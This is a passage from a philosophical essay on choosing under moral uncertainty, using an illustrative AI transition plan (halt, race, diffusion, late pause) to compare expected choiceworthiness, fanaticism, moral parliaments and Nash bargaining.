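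| Libertarian score for the race | Person-affecting score for diffusion | Race total | Diffusion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 57 | 59.5 |
| 0 | 60 | 45 | 53.5 |
| 80 | 60 | 57 | 53.5 |
| 0 | 80 | 45 | 59.5 |

If high scores are paired only with high scores and low scores only with low ones, diffusion is always best and the race is not permitted. If a high score can be paired with a low one, the race is also permitted. Nothing in libertarian or person-affecting ethics seems to settle how to pair the scores, and having a common unit doesn't help.

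Carr considers several responses:

- **Use only the ends of each range.** The planner could give every plan its lowest score on each view, which makes diffusion the winner by 53.5 to 45. But rules like this lose information. Someone torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant may stay torn if the Taiwanese one takes a dollar off. If both meals have the same highest and lowest scores, the dollar would wrongly settle the matter.
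- **Allow every combination.** This avoids arbitrary pairings and permits the race. It goes wrong when views share values. If it is indeterminate how much an extra century of life is worth to an existing person, the longtermist and person-affecting views should give it the same value each time we make it exact.
- **Allow only some combinations.** Carr finds this acceptable, but a planner may not know which combinations to allow, and including a single extra one can make a forbidden plan permissible.

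In Carr's preferred solution, the planner divides her credence among claims about how the plans compare, rather than among complete theories. One claim might be "the halt is slightly better than diffusion" and another "the halt is far better, though by no exact amount". Because she defines these claims in relation to each other, she doesn't have to match up the scores of separate theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies to an earlier version of this proposal that Carr designed for exact scores. Aboodi argues that the need to justify comparisons of value doesn't come from theories as such, so it remains when we drop them. A planner who thinks the halt is far better if future people count still needs a reason to think it is far better, not just better. Aboodi still thinks planners can put Carr's method into practice.

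## When one view's very high stakes decide the choice

The halt wins in the running example once a longtermist point is worth more than about 1.69 points on the other views. That may seem fair, since the planner has more credence in the longtermist view than in any other. But suppose she comes to think it is almost certainly wrong. She cuts her credence in it from 0.40 to 0.01 and raises the others in proportion, to 0.495 for the person-affecting view and 0.2475 each for the partialist and libertarian views. If a longtermist point is worth w points on those views, the totals are:

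| Plan | Expected choiceworthiness | w = 1 | w = 50 | w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | w | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Race | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Diffusion | 66.8 + 0.4w | 67.2 | 86.8 | 466.8 |

The race wins if w is below about 43, diffusion wins between 43 and 111, and the halt wins above 111. In the previous section, w was about 1,000 with ten trillion future people. Bostrom's figure for the Virgo Supercluster was 10²³ people at a time. Counting just one such generation makes w about ten trillion, so the halt wins unless her credence in the longtermist view is below about one in nine trillion.

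Philosophers call it swamping, or fanaticism, when a view that someone considers almost certainly false settles her choice because so much is at stake on it. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this happens systematically with the Total View, on which the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being. However low a person's credence in the Total View, it outweighs a wide range of rival views once the populations at stake are large enough. They think it very plausible that real populations are large enough. In one of their cases, which closely resembles the race, a risky action makes people alive now better off but raises the chance of human extinction.

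Other kinds of theory can also decide the choice because of their very high stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person is in the first, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the second. The robot has 0.99 credence in a theory that maximises the expected number of lives saved, which scores the first room −2 and the second −1. It has 0.01 credence in an absolute duty to save the person known to be in danger, which scores the first room −1,000 and the second −10,000. Weighted by credence, the scores total −11.98 for the first room and −100.99 for the second, so the robot chooses the first room even though it has only 0.01 credence in the theory that favours it.

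### Accepting the result

A planner could accept that she should act on the small chance, as people often do when they are unsure of the facts. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of wearing a seatbelt, which makes sense although a crash is unlikely. The comparison is a reasonable defence of acting on a credence of 0.01, but a much weaker one of acting on a credence of one in a trillion.

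The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests either accepting the result or having at most an infinitesimal credence in any theory that would swamp the rest. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Having zero credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, but they can easily imagine evidence that would, such as all one's intellectual peers coming to believe the theory after long reflection.

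Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* defends accepting fanaticism even without expected value theory, arguing that denying it has implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

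Any way of ranking these gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- It is reckless if it gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is timid if it sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It violates transitivity if it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

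Newberry and Ord apply this trilemma, which they credit to Beckstead, to moral uncertainty. Credence replaces probability, and reckless rules are called fanatical. They think a rule that isn't fanatical almost unavoidably violates transitivity. Under My Favourite Option, for example, one view's very high stakes can't decide the choice, but the rule can rank the three AI plans in a cycle.

Recklessness has problems beyond the devil's bargain. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite good. They imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can produce infinite value. If these people were reckless, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for a way to produce it instead of building a utopia.

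A blog post in reply, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), recommends setting formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradoxes like these. That may be sensible, but the planner still has to decide how much a 1 per cent credence in longtermism should count.

### Capping the stakes

She could make her rule timid by limiting how much any view can have at stake. If w can't exceed 100, diffusion wins when her credence in longtermism is 0.01, and the halt still wins when it is 0.40. But with a limit of 120, the halt wins in both cases. Nothing in the four views gives her a reason to choose one limit over the other.

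On a less arbitrary version, value itself has an upper limit, so extra good lives add less and less as the total approaches it. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe too. Suppose ten billion happy years bring a life very close to the limit, and someone must choose between two coin flips. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. With the limit, the first flip can be better, because the extra second matters more than all the extra years. The value of helping people would also depend on what happens in places we can't affect. If enough good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be worth almost nothing.

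MacAskill and colleagues answer the fanaticism objection mainly by pointing out that tiny probabilities of huge rewards cause the same trouble when only the facts are uncertain. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024) doubts this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. A person can perhaps put an upper limit on her own utility function, but she can't limit how much value is at stake according to the moral theories she is unsure about. On some of these theories, every additional happy person adds as much value as the last, and a planner can't honestly rule out all of them.

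Beckstead and Thomas prove a version of this point. They assume that the planner and each of her theories rank gambles by expected utility, and that she follows her theories whenever they agree. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every α is positive. If just one of the theories has no upper limit, neither does the sum. So she has to be reckless even if she is nearly certain that recklessness is wrong.

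### Equal scales, medians and no comparisons

Normalization prevents swamping by giving equally credible views equal influence. With every view on the 0 to 100 scale, w is 1, and the race ranks highest when the planner's credence in longtermism is 0.01. But if she normalizes over these three plans alone, the longtermist view would have the same influence even if the plans' extinction risks differed by one in a million instead of 20 percentage points. Baker considers this insensitivity to stakes unacceptable.

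Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the median. The planner lists a plan's scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at which her running total of credence reaches one half. With 0.01 credence in longtermism, the race has a median of 100, diffusion 70 and the halt 0, whatever w is. This rule avoids fanaticism, but it is too insensitive to stakes. Even at her original credence of 0.40, the halt's median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the future contained a trillion times as many people. Medians also depend on each view's zero point, which is arbitrary in the running example.

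She could instead deny that the views have a common unit and use a rule that doesn't compare stakes, but such a rule has the faults described earlier. Swamping is worst between the longtermist and person-affecting views, and the denial is least convincing there because those two views can share a unit.

### Asking what the planner would want

Makins traces swamping to the use of each theory's own scores, and would have the planner ask instead how much she would desire a plan if the theory were true. If d(A | Tᵢ) is the strength of that desire, she maximizes

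ED(A) = Σᵢ cᵢ × d(A | Tᵢ).

These desires all belong to one person, so she can compare them. She can include a view that has no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, by imagining it is true and asking what she would then want. Perhaps her preference for the halt if longtermism were true would be 20 times as strong as her preference for the race if the person-affecting view were true, rather than ten trillion times as strong. With w at 20, the race wins when her credence in longtermism is 0.01, and the halt wins when it is 0.40. Stakes still affect the choice, but a view's enormous stakes are not enough to decide it.

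This works only if her desires are weaker than the theory's stakes call for. MacAskill and colleagues have in mind someone whose preferences match whichever moral theory she is considering, and the high-stakes theory would still decide her choices. Makins replies that if someone has such extreme desires, it isn't clear why her decisions shouldn't be highly sensitive to them. On Makins's account, rationality is about serving one's ends, so caring less about morality than a theory demands isn't irrational, though it may be morally wrong.

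That makes the proposal a poor guide for a planner who wants to know how much she should care. It also suits a private donor better than a government, which has no single set of desires and has to justify its choice to people who want different things.

### Do astronomical stakes favour the halt?

Swamping lets the longtermist view decide the choice, but that view needn't rank the halt first. Its scores of 90 for the halt, 70 for the race and 78 for diffusion are based on the assumptions that the halt eventually ends and that extinction leaves nothing of value behind. The next table relaxes these assumptions. In it, a permanent halt is worthless, AI takeovers cause all extinctions under the race and diffusion, and other dangers cause all extinctions under the halt. Like the rest of the example, the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

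| Assumption | Halt | Race | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 90 | 70 | 78 |
| 15% chance that the halt never ends | 76.5 | 70 | 78 |
| Another 13 percentage points of extinction risk during the halt | 77 | 70 | 78 |
| A future run by AI successors is worth 60% of one that people steer | 90 | 88 | 91.2 |
| 5% chance that the halt never ends, and successors' future worth 40% | 85.5 | 82 | 86.8 |

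Each change puts diffusion first. In the last row, two fairly modest doubts are enough.

The stakes are therefore huge on both sides, and small differences in probability determine which plan they favour. If w is ten trillion and the credence in longtermism is 0.01, a difference of about two in a trillion in the risk of extinction outweighs everything the other three views have at stake. Nobody can predict the effect of an AI treaty to within a few percentage points, let alone that precisely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem with infinite rewards, where only changes in probability matter and we often can't assess them. They call the result a paralysing state of "cluelessness".

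In the 2025 effective altruism debate, one participant argued that the stakes justify delay if it reduces the risk of catastrophe even slightly. The critic of delay replied that the same reasoning would support acceleration if AI systems might have better values than ours, and that acting on odds of 51 to 49 would mean constantly changing strategy. This reply doesn't show that the considerations cancel out, because a planner who has good reason to think that a temporary halt would cut the total risk by several percentage points can still back it on longtermist grounds. But the size of the future isn't a reason to believe that forecast, and only makes it count for more in her decision, along with any mistakes in it.

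### Absolute rights

An absolute right can outweigh even the longtermist view. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in a view on which lying is never permissible. If we represent that prohibition as an infinite wrong, Doug shouldn't lie, however small his credence in the view that forbids it.

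In the same way, a one-in-a-million credence in an absolute right against imposed risk would rule out the race and diffusion, however many future lives were at stake. But an equally small credence in an absolute right against coercion would rule out the halt. Every plan would then have an infinite wrong counted against it, so we could no longer rank the plans by their totals. If a plan also had some chance of being infinitely right, its expected choiceworthiness would be undefined.

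The planner could try to minimize the chance of an infinite wrong. Suppose the halt is certain to coerce people but imposes no risk, diffusion is certain to impose risk but coerces nobody, and the race is certain to impose risk and has a 60 per cent chance of coercing people. Suppose also that her credence is 0.002 in the right against coercion and 0.001 in the right against imposed risk. The chance of an infinite wrong is then 0.002 for the halt, 0.001 for diffusion and 0.0022 for the race, so she chooses diffusion. If we swap the two credences, she chooses the halt. Two views that she almost entirely rejects would therefore decide her choice. Baker objects to a similar rule because it ignores finite goods and harms, however large.

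MacAskill and colleagues offer two ways to limit this effect. One is to compare the theories on a different scale. Doug could assume that they agree on how bad it is to lie, rather than on the value of saving a life. Saving ten lives is then infinitely important on the utilitarian view too. If he gives this second scale about a hundredth as much credence as he gives the absolute prohibition, he should lie. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the first scale seems more natural.

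The other approach is to treat an absolutist view as one that only ranks options, and so give it a vote instead of a score.

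## Choosing by moral parliament

A planner can give votes to every moral view, not just the absolutist ones. Bostrom suggested this in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Someone unsure which moral view is right imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

Bostrom had the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The post describes it as "a kind of metaphor" that seems to get things roughly right. Its example is a person with 0.9 credence in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism, the view that everyone's total happiness is what matters. The few utilitarian delegates would give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the one they care about most, so this person might donate part of her income to reduce existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.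 Newberry and Ord published the first formal treatment of the idea in 2021.

### The procedure

In Newberry and Ord's version, the planner imagines 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. She puts a motion to them, such as which AI transition plan to back. The delegates then negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Finally, each delegate casts one vote.

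If the option with the most votes won (plurality voting), a view with more than half the delegates would always get its way and have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so a plan with 15 of 100 votes has a 15 per cent chance. Even a large majority then gains by persuading a small minority to switch to an option the majority minds less.

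A real lottery would sometimes select a plan that hardly anyone supports. Bostrom's post proposes a way to avoid this, which Newberry and Ord keep. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the planner adopts the plan with the most votes. The planner can stipulate this belief because the delegates are imaginary, while members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery takes place.

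High stakes don't give a view more delegates. A planner with 0.01 credence in the longtermist view gives it one delegate in 100, whether the future holds a billion people or 10²³. She also doesn't need an exchange rate between views. Counting longtermism as one theory or two makes no difference, because the same delegates can vote together.

### Three plans and 100 delegates

The credences in the running example give the longtermist view 40 delegates, the person-affecting view 30, and the partialist and libertarian views 15 each. If all the delegates vote for their first choice, the race wins a plurality vote 45 to 40 to 15, as it did under My Favourite Option.

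But diffusion wins if the delegates compare the plans two at a time. It beats the race by 55 to 45, because the longtermists and libertarians both prefer it, and it beats the halt by 60 to 40. Other voting rules are split in the same way:

| Voting rule | Halt | Race | Diffusion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 45 | 15 | Race |
| Instant run-off, last round | 40 | 60 | out | Race |
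| Borda count | 80 | 105 | 115 | Diffusion |
| Approval of any plan scoring at least 40 | 40 | 60 | 85 | Diffusion |
| Approval of any plan scoring at least 75 | 40 | 45 | 15 | Race |
| Credence-weighted average score | 40 | 51 | 56.5 | Diffusion |

(An instant run-off drops the plan with the fewest first-choice votes and passes those votes to the delegates' next choice. The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second place.)

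The last row is expected choiceworthiness again. Newberry and Ord point out that it amounts to a parliament in which delegates honestly score every option and never bargain. They concede that political theorists haven't agreed on the best way to run a parliament, and that fully specifying a moral parliament may be as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

These counts leave out negotiation, which can change the result again. Delegates who believe in the lottery judge a deal by how it changes their view's expected score. With no deal, the lottery is worth 46 to the longtermists, 55.5 to the person-affecting delegates and 49.5 to the partialists. If 15 longtermists and all 30 person-affecting delegates agree to vote for diffusion, the lottery's value rises to 49 for the longtermists and 57 for the person-affecting delegates.

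The partialists drop to 33 under the deal, so they offer to move four of their own votes to the halt if the longtermists turn it down. The longtermists would then get 50 and the partialists 45.5, which both groups prefer to the deal.

| | Halt | Race | Diffusion | Winner by plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 45 | 15 | Race |
| Longtermists trade with person-affecting delegates | 25 | 15 | 60 | Diffusion |
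| Partialists outbid them | 44 | 41 | 15 | Halt |

The partialists have now caused the plan they like least to win. They thought giving up four votes would lower the race's chance of winning by only four percentage points, because they didn't know that the planner would choose the plan with the most votes. Newberry and Ord don't specify when the bargaining stops, so any of the three plans could win. This is a good reason to want a more exact theory of bargaining, such as the one in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

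### A fourth plan

Delegates can also propose new plans. Suppose one proposes Bostrom's late pause, a fast advance followed by a stop before full deployment. Its scores, again illustrative, are 75 on the longtermist view, 90 on the person-affecting view, 60 on the partialist view and 50 on the libertarian view.

The longtermist score assumes that the pause removes much of the danger, though less than the halt would. The person-affecting score assumes that it delays better medicine by only a few years. The partialist's country keeps its lead until the pause and then risks losing some of it, and the libertarian dislikes the coercion but expects it to end. (The evidence for assumptions like these comes later.)

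If the delegates can't agree, they expect a lottery over their first choices, with a 40 per cent chance of the halt, 45 per cent of the race and 15 per cent of diffusion. The lottery is worth 0.40 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 = 46 to the longtermists. The same method gives the lottery's value for the other delegates.

| View | Late pause | Lottery over first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 75 | 46 |
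| Person-affecting | 90 | 55.5 |
| Partialist | 60 | 49.5 |
| Libertarian | 50 | 33 |

Every delegate prefers the late pause to the lottery, so all 100 have a reason to agree on it. Expected choiceworthiness also favours it, at 73.5 compared with 56.5 for diffusion. In pairwise votes it beats the race by 55 to 45, the halt by 60 to 40 and diffusion by 85 to 15.

Without negotiation, however, the late pause would get no votes under plurality, because no view ranks it first. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option would not select it either, for the same reason. Unanimity is also more fragile than one would expect from the averages. If the partialists' score for the plan fell from 60 to 49, they would prefer the lottery, though the other 85 delegates could still pass the plan.

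An absolutist delegation would be harder to win over. If the libertarians regarded any coercion as forbidden, they would refuse the late pause, since it makes coercion certain and the lottery doesn't. But they would still have only 15 votes, whereas treating coercion as infinitely wrong can decide the result of an expected choiceworthiness calculation.

### Holding the delegates to a deal

The late pause is easier to agree on than to stick to, because each group gains by defecting alone. If everyone else votes for the pause as promised, the person-affecting delegates can switch back to the race and raise their score from a certain 90 to an expected 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 100 = 93. The longtermists would go from 75 to 85 by defecting alone, the partialists from 60 to 66, and the libertarians from 50 to 57.5. If all of them defect, they get the lottery, which is worse for every group than the late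 pause.

*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes this weakness in real voting. When a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, voters have no incentive to name a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice.

An earlier paper, *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010), offers a remedy. Each voter fills in two ballots, one naming a consensus option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise a randomly drawn favourite wins. In their example, six members of a committee of ten favour A, four favour B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. If a majority vote settled any disagreement, the six would block C and get A. With the random draw, blocking C gives them only a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B,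 so they accept C.

Under this rule, a delegate who abandons the late pause brings back the whole lottery, which benefits no view. Diffusion beats the halt and the race in pairwise votes, but the same test rules it out as a consensus because the longtermists would get 46 from the lottery instead of 40, and the partialists would get 49.5 instead of 30.

Requiring unanimity gives one stubborn delegate a veto. The 2024 paper avoids this by letting voters commit to moving their votes to the compromise only if enough other votes move too. Newberry and Ord seem to assume that delegates keep their promises, and a planner who runs the parliament in her head could stipulate that they do.

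### Does a parliament find better compromises?

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. They imagine two options, each excellent on one view and barely acceptable on the other, and think that a middling option would be more appropriate than either. Suppose the planner has equal credence in two views and they score the options like this:

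| Option | View 1 | View 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Newberry and Ord are right that expected choiceworthiness never selects C, whatever the planner's credences and the exchange rate she uses between the views. But the delegates wouldn't select C either if they maximize expected value by their own view's standard, because the alternative, a coin toss between A and B, is worth 55 to each side and C is worth only 50.

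A partial deal doesn't help. Each side loses 50 points for every vote it moves to C and gains 40 for every vote the other side moves there, so each would insist that the other move more votes than it does.

So the argument works only if the delegates dislike risk. For example, if they cared about the square root of their score, C would be worth about 7.1 to each side and the coin toss about 6.6. This risk aversion is hard to justify if the scores come from a view's judgements about gambles, as they can in the running example, because the scores then already reflect the view's attitude to risk. A delegate who then turns down a gamble worth 55 for a certain 50 isn't representing the view faithfully.

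The claim is much more convincing if C is a better compromise, scoring 60 on both views. Expected choiceworthiness now selects C, but only if a point on view 1 is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 points on view 2. The delegates would agree on C at any exchange rate, because each side compares 60 with 55 on its own scale.

The two rules can also disagree when the exchange rate is one to one. If the planner's credence in view 1 rises to 0.7, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 73 and C still has 60. In the parliament, view 1 has 70 delegates and view 2 has 30. If 30 delegates from each view agree to vote for C, view 1's expected score rises from 73 to 76 and view 2's from 37 to 40. C then wins by 60 votes to 40. A parliament can therefore choose compromises that the other rule rejects, provided they are better than a lottery between the extremes.

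Some experimental evidence suggests that voting without uncertainty makes compromise less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained simulated agents whose choices depended on a vote between two moral theories, each with a budget of votes weighted by credence. A runaway trolley was heading for a crowd, and the agent could do nothing, divert it towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. Pushing was best on the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing was best on the other, which counted only harm that the agent caused.

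Diverting the trolley was the obvious compromise, but apart from minor glitches the agents never chose it. They did exactly what the theory with slightly more credence favored. When the researchers withheld the identity of each theory's rival during training, the agents sometimes diverted the trolley. This fits Newberry and Ord's reason for having delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, which is that delegates who know they will win have nothing to gain from compromising. The test was simple, though, and didn't allow the theories to negotiate.

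### Cycles, agendas and the size of a motion

Pairwise voting doesn't always produce a winner. If we again swap the partialist's scores for the halt and diffusion, the parliament has the same cycle as My Favourite Option: the race beats the halt, the halt beats diffusion, and diffusion beats the race.

Whoever sets the order of votes can then choose the result, because the plan left out of the first vote always wins. If the delegates vote first on the halt against diffusion, the halt wins and then loses to the race. If they start with the race against the halt, the race wins and then loses to diffusion. Putting the late pause to the vote as well would end this particular cycle, because it still beats all three other plans.

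Under plurality, as with My Favourite Option, the result depends on how the plans are listed, so splitting the race into two versions could let the halt win. Delegates who believe in the lottery have no motive to do this, because the halt's chance in the lottery would stay at 40 per cent. But the planner could do it accidentally by describing one plan in more detail than the others.

She also has to decide how much to put into a single motion. Imagine four separate motions:

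- inspections of large training runs, which the longtermists want
- faster approval of medicines designed by AI, for the person-affecting delegates
- domestic priority for new chips, for the partialists
- limits on government surveillance, for the libertarians

Suppose passing a motion gives 10 points to the view whose delegates want it and takes 1 point from every other view. If the delegates vote on each motion separately, by plurality and without trading votes, they reject all four, because even the longtermists have only 40 votes. If they vote on all four as a package, everyone supports it, because each view gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7.

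Gustafsson argues that rules which avoid comparing value across theories are generally open to this kind of failure, in which a series of choices is worse by every theory's standard. Newberry and Ord agree that narrow motions are a problem for their parliament. The risk shrinks as the planner bundles more decisions together. It disappears if the delegates meet once to settle every choice she will ever face, but nobody could work out what they would decide.

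Newberry and Ord settle for a common-sense rule, which is to convene the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly clear. For someone planning the AI transition, this probably means putting the whole plan to the delegates as one motion, including inspections, compensation and the conditions for ending a pause. These details give the delegates much more to trade than a simple choice between a halt and a race would.

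### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, has built software that simulates such a parliament for charitable giving. The user first chooses some worldviews. The tool describes each worldview by its attitude to risk and by how much weight the worldview gives to different beneficiaries (humans, birds, shrimp and so on), to present and future individuals, to creating good versus preventing harm, and to values such as pleasure or justice.

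The user then picks from 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale (roughly the good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects mattered morally), a breakdown of who benefits and how, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or doing unusually well. The tool combines these into a score for each project on each worldview. For example, a project that helps only shrimp is worth nothing on a worldview that gives no weight to animals.

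Last, the user assigns delegates and chooses a method for combining the scores. The options include My Favourite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, approval voting, ranked-choice voting, Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview's delegates spend its share of the budget.

Rethink Priorities filled one parliament using a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They had money to divide among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and preventing global catastrophes. The outcome depended on the decision method. My Favourite Theory favoured preventing catastrophes. Expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk, while ranked-choice voting gave it all to shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and the moral marketplace spread the money most widely.

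The head of the organization later ran the tool with other credences. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, reports that the same moral and factual assumptions could send at least 75 per cent of the money to any of the three causes, depending on the method. Adding a single project on pest control to a list of nine also changed the results substantially under the Borda count. Davis adds that many methods leave important details open. Approval voting, for instance, needs a threshold for how good an option must be before a delegate approves of it, and there is no natural place to set one. (In the running example, the threshold decides between the race and diffusion.)

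These results show how much the choice of method can matter, but not which method is best. They also depend on scores for imaginary projects, and the tool's creators found it hard to agree on many of the scores. Money is also easier to divide than an AI transition plan. A funder could give 40 per cent of her grants to groups that campaign for a halt, but a government can't halt AI development by 40 per cent.

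### Whose weights?

So far, the number of delegates for each view has depended on one planner's credences. The parliament built from the survey instead gives a view more delegates if more people hold it. Writers on AI sometimes switch between these two ways of assigning delegates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes that AI systems consult an automated moral parliament, and describes it both as a group of simulated stakeholders and as delegates in proportion to how likely each theory is to be true. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could take an agent's credences from their own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders.

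These approaches can allocate seats very differently. Suppose every citizen has a credence of 0.6 in the longtermist view and 0.4 in the person-affecting view. A survey that asks people which view they identify with most would give the longtermists all 100 seats, but a planner who shared the citizens' uncertainty would give them 60.

The weights can also change which plan is chosen. Suppose a poll gave the longtermist view 15 seats, the person-affecting view 40, the partialist view 30 and the libertarian view 15. With the same scores as before, the race would have a higher weighted average (76) than the late pause (72.75). The partialists would also no longer agree to the late pause, since the lottery would be worth 74.5 to them.

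Public opinion is some evidence about which view is right, so a planner can consider it when she sets her credences. But a popular view can be wrong. Polls also leave out future generations, and usually foreigners, and the views differ partly over the interests of these groups.

A government may still have good reason to use public opinion, because it acts on behalf of people who disagree. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, treat uncertainty about morality and disagreement between reasonable citizens as closely related problems that philosophers have mostly studied separately. Fairness is a much stronger argument when citizens disagree than when a planner is uncertain, because outvoting a minority of citizens every time may wrong them, while a theory in which the planner has little credence cannot be wronged.

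A parliament of real people also couldn't use the imaginary lottery, because its members would learn how the planner really counts the votes. In an online experiment by Heitzig and colleagues, participants chose between voting methods for dividing money, including one that used real chance. A sizeable share preferred that method, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. The researchers recommend such methods only for frequent group decisions that aren't momentous, which rules out choosing an AI transition plan.

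## Choosing by bargaining between the views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament's open-ended negotiations with a formula from economics. They leave out the voting and imagine that each moral view has one representative, and that these representatives bargain over what the planner should do.

### Multiplying the gains

The formula needs a disagreement point, which is what each representative would get if they failed to agree. A view's gain from a plan is the plan's score minus the view's score at the disagreement point. The planner raises each gain to the power of her credence in the view, multiplies the results together and chooses the plan with the highest product:

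N(A) = Πᵢ (CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^cᵢ.

Here dᵢ is view i's score at the disagreement point. The planner considers only plans that leave no view below that score.

This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 for bargainers with equal power. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only Nash's rule satisfies:

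- Rescaling a bargainer's scores doesn't change the result.
- No other available option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for all the rest.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt relax the condition about identical positions, so that a view with more credence gets more influence.

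The planner doesn't need to put the views' scores on a common scale. If she multiplies all the longtermist scores by 1,000, every plan's product becomes 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as large, and the plans stay in the same order. Adding a constant to a view's scores makes no difference either, because it raises the disagreement score by the same amount. Nor does splitting a view into versions that agree about the plans. If she divides her 0.40 credence in longtermism evenly between two such versions, she multiplies by x^0.2 twice, which equals x^0.4.

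### What if the representatives can't agree?

Theories don't really bargain, so no fact about the world settles the disagreement point, which is what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points without committing to any. One is the moral parliament's lottery over the views' favourite plans. Another gives each view the score it assigns to its worst available plan, although there may be no single plan that every view ranks worst. The disagreement point could also be whatever happens if the planner does nothing, which for AI might mean that the race continues.

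In the running example, the disagreement point decides the result:

| If the representatives fail to agree | Result with three plans | Result with the late pause added |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks the plan | The lottery (40% halt, 45% race, 15% diffusion) | Late pause |
| Every view gets its worst score | Diffusion | Late pause |
| The race goes on | Race | Race |

With three plans and the lottery as the disagreement point, the representatives keep the lottery because they can't find an alternative that all of them would accept. Raising diffusion's chance by one percentage point would require the other two plans to lose one point between them. The longtermist values diffusion at 40 per cent of the halt, so she will give up at most 0.4 points of the halt's chance. The partialist will give up at most 0.3 points of the race's chance, so together they offer only 0.7 points. Lowering diffusion's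 chance by a point also fails, because the libertarian would want the race's chance to rise by 2.5 points in return. The longtermist would refuse, since 1.5 of those points would have to come from the halt.

If every view gets its worst score (0 in the example) when bargaining fails, diffusion has a product of about 52 and the lottery 47. The halt and the race both have a product of 0, because each is the worst plan on at least one view. If the race instead continues when bargaining fails, the person-affecting and partialist representatives get their favourite plan without a deal, so they veto every alternative, including the late pause.

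The formula therefore lets the planner avoid comparing values across views, but she has to choose a disagreement point instead. The default race is the hardest choice to defend. It may be a good prediction of what will happen without a plan, but it gives the two views that favour the race a veto just because the race is already under way, which has nothing to do with how likely those views are to be right.

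### Gambling with a civilization's future

A planner who took the lottery literally would draw a plan at random. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case in which someone has 0.10 credence in a view on which she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 0.90 in a view that forbids it. A lottery would give her a 10 per cent chance of having to push him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

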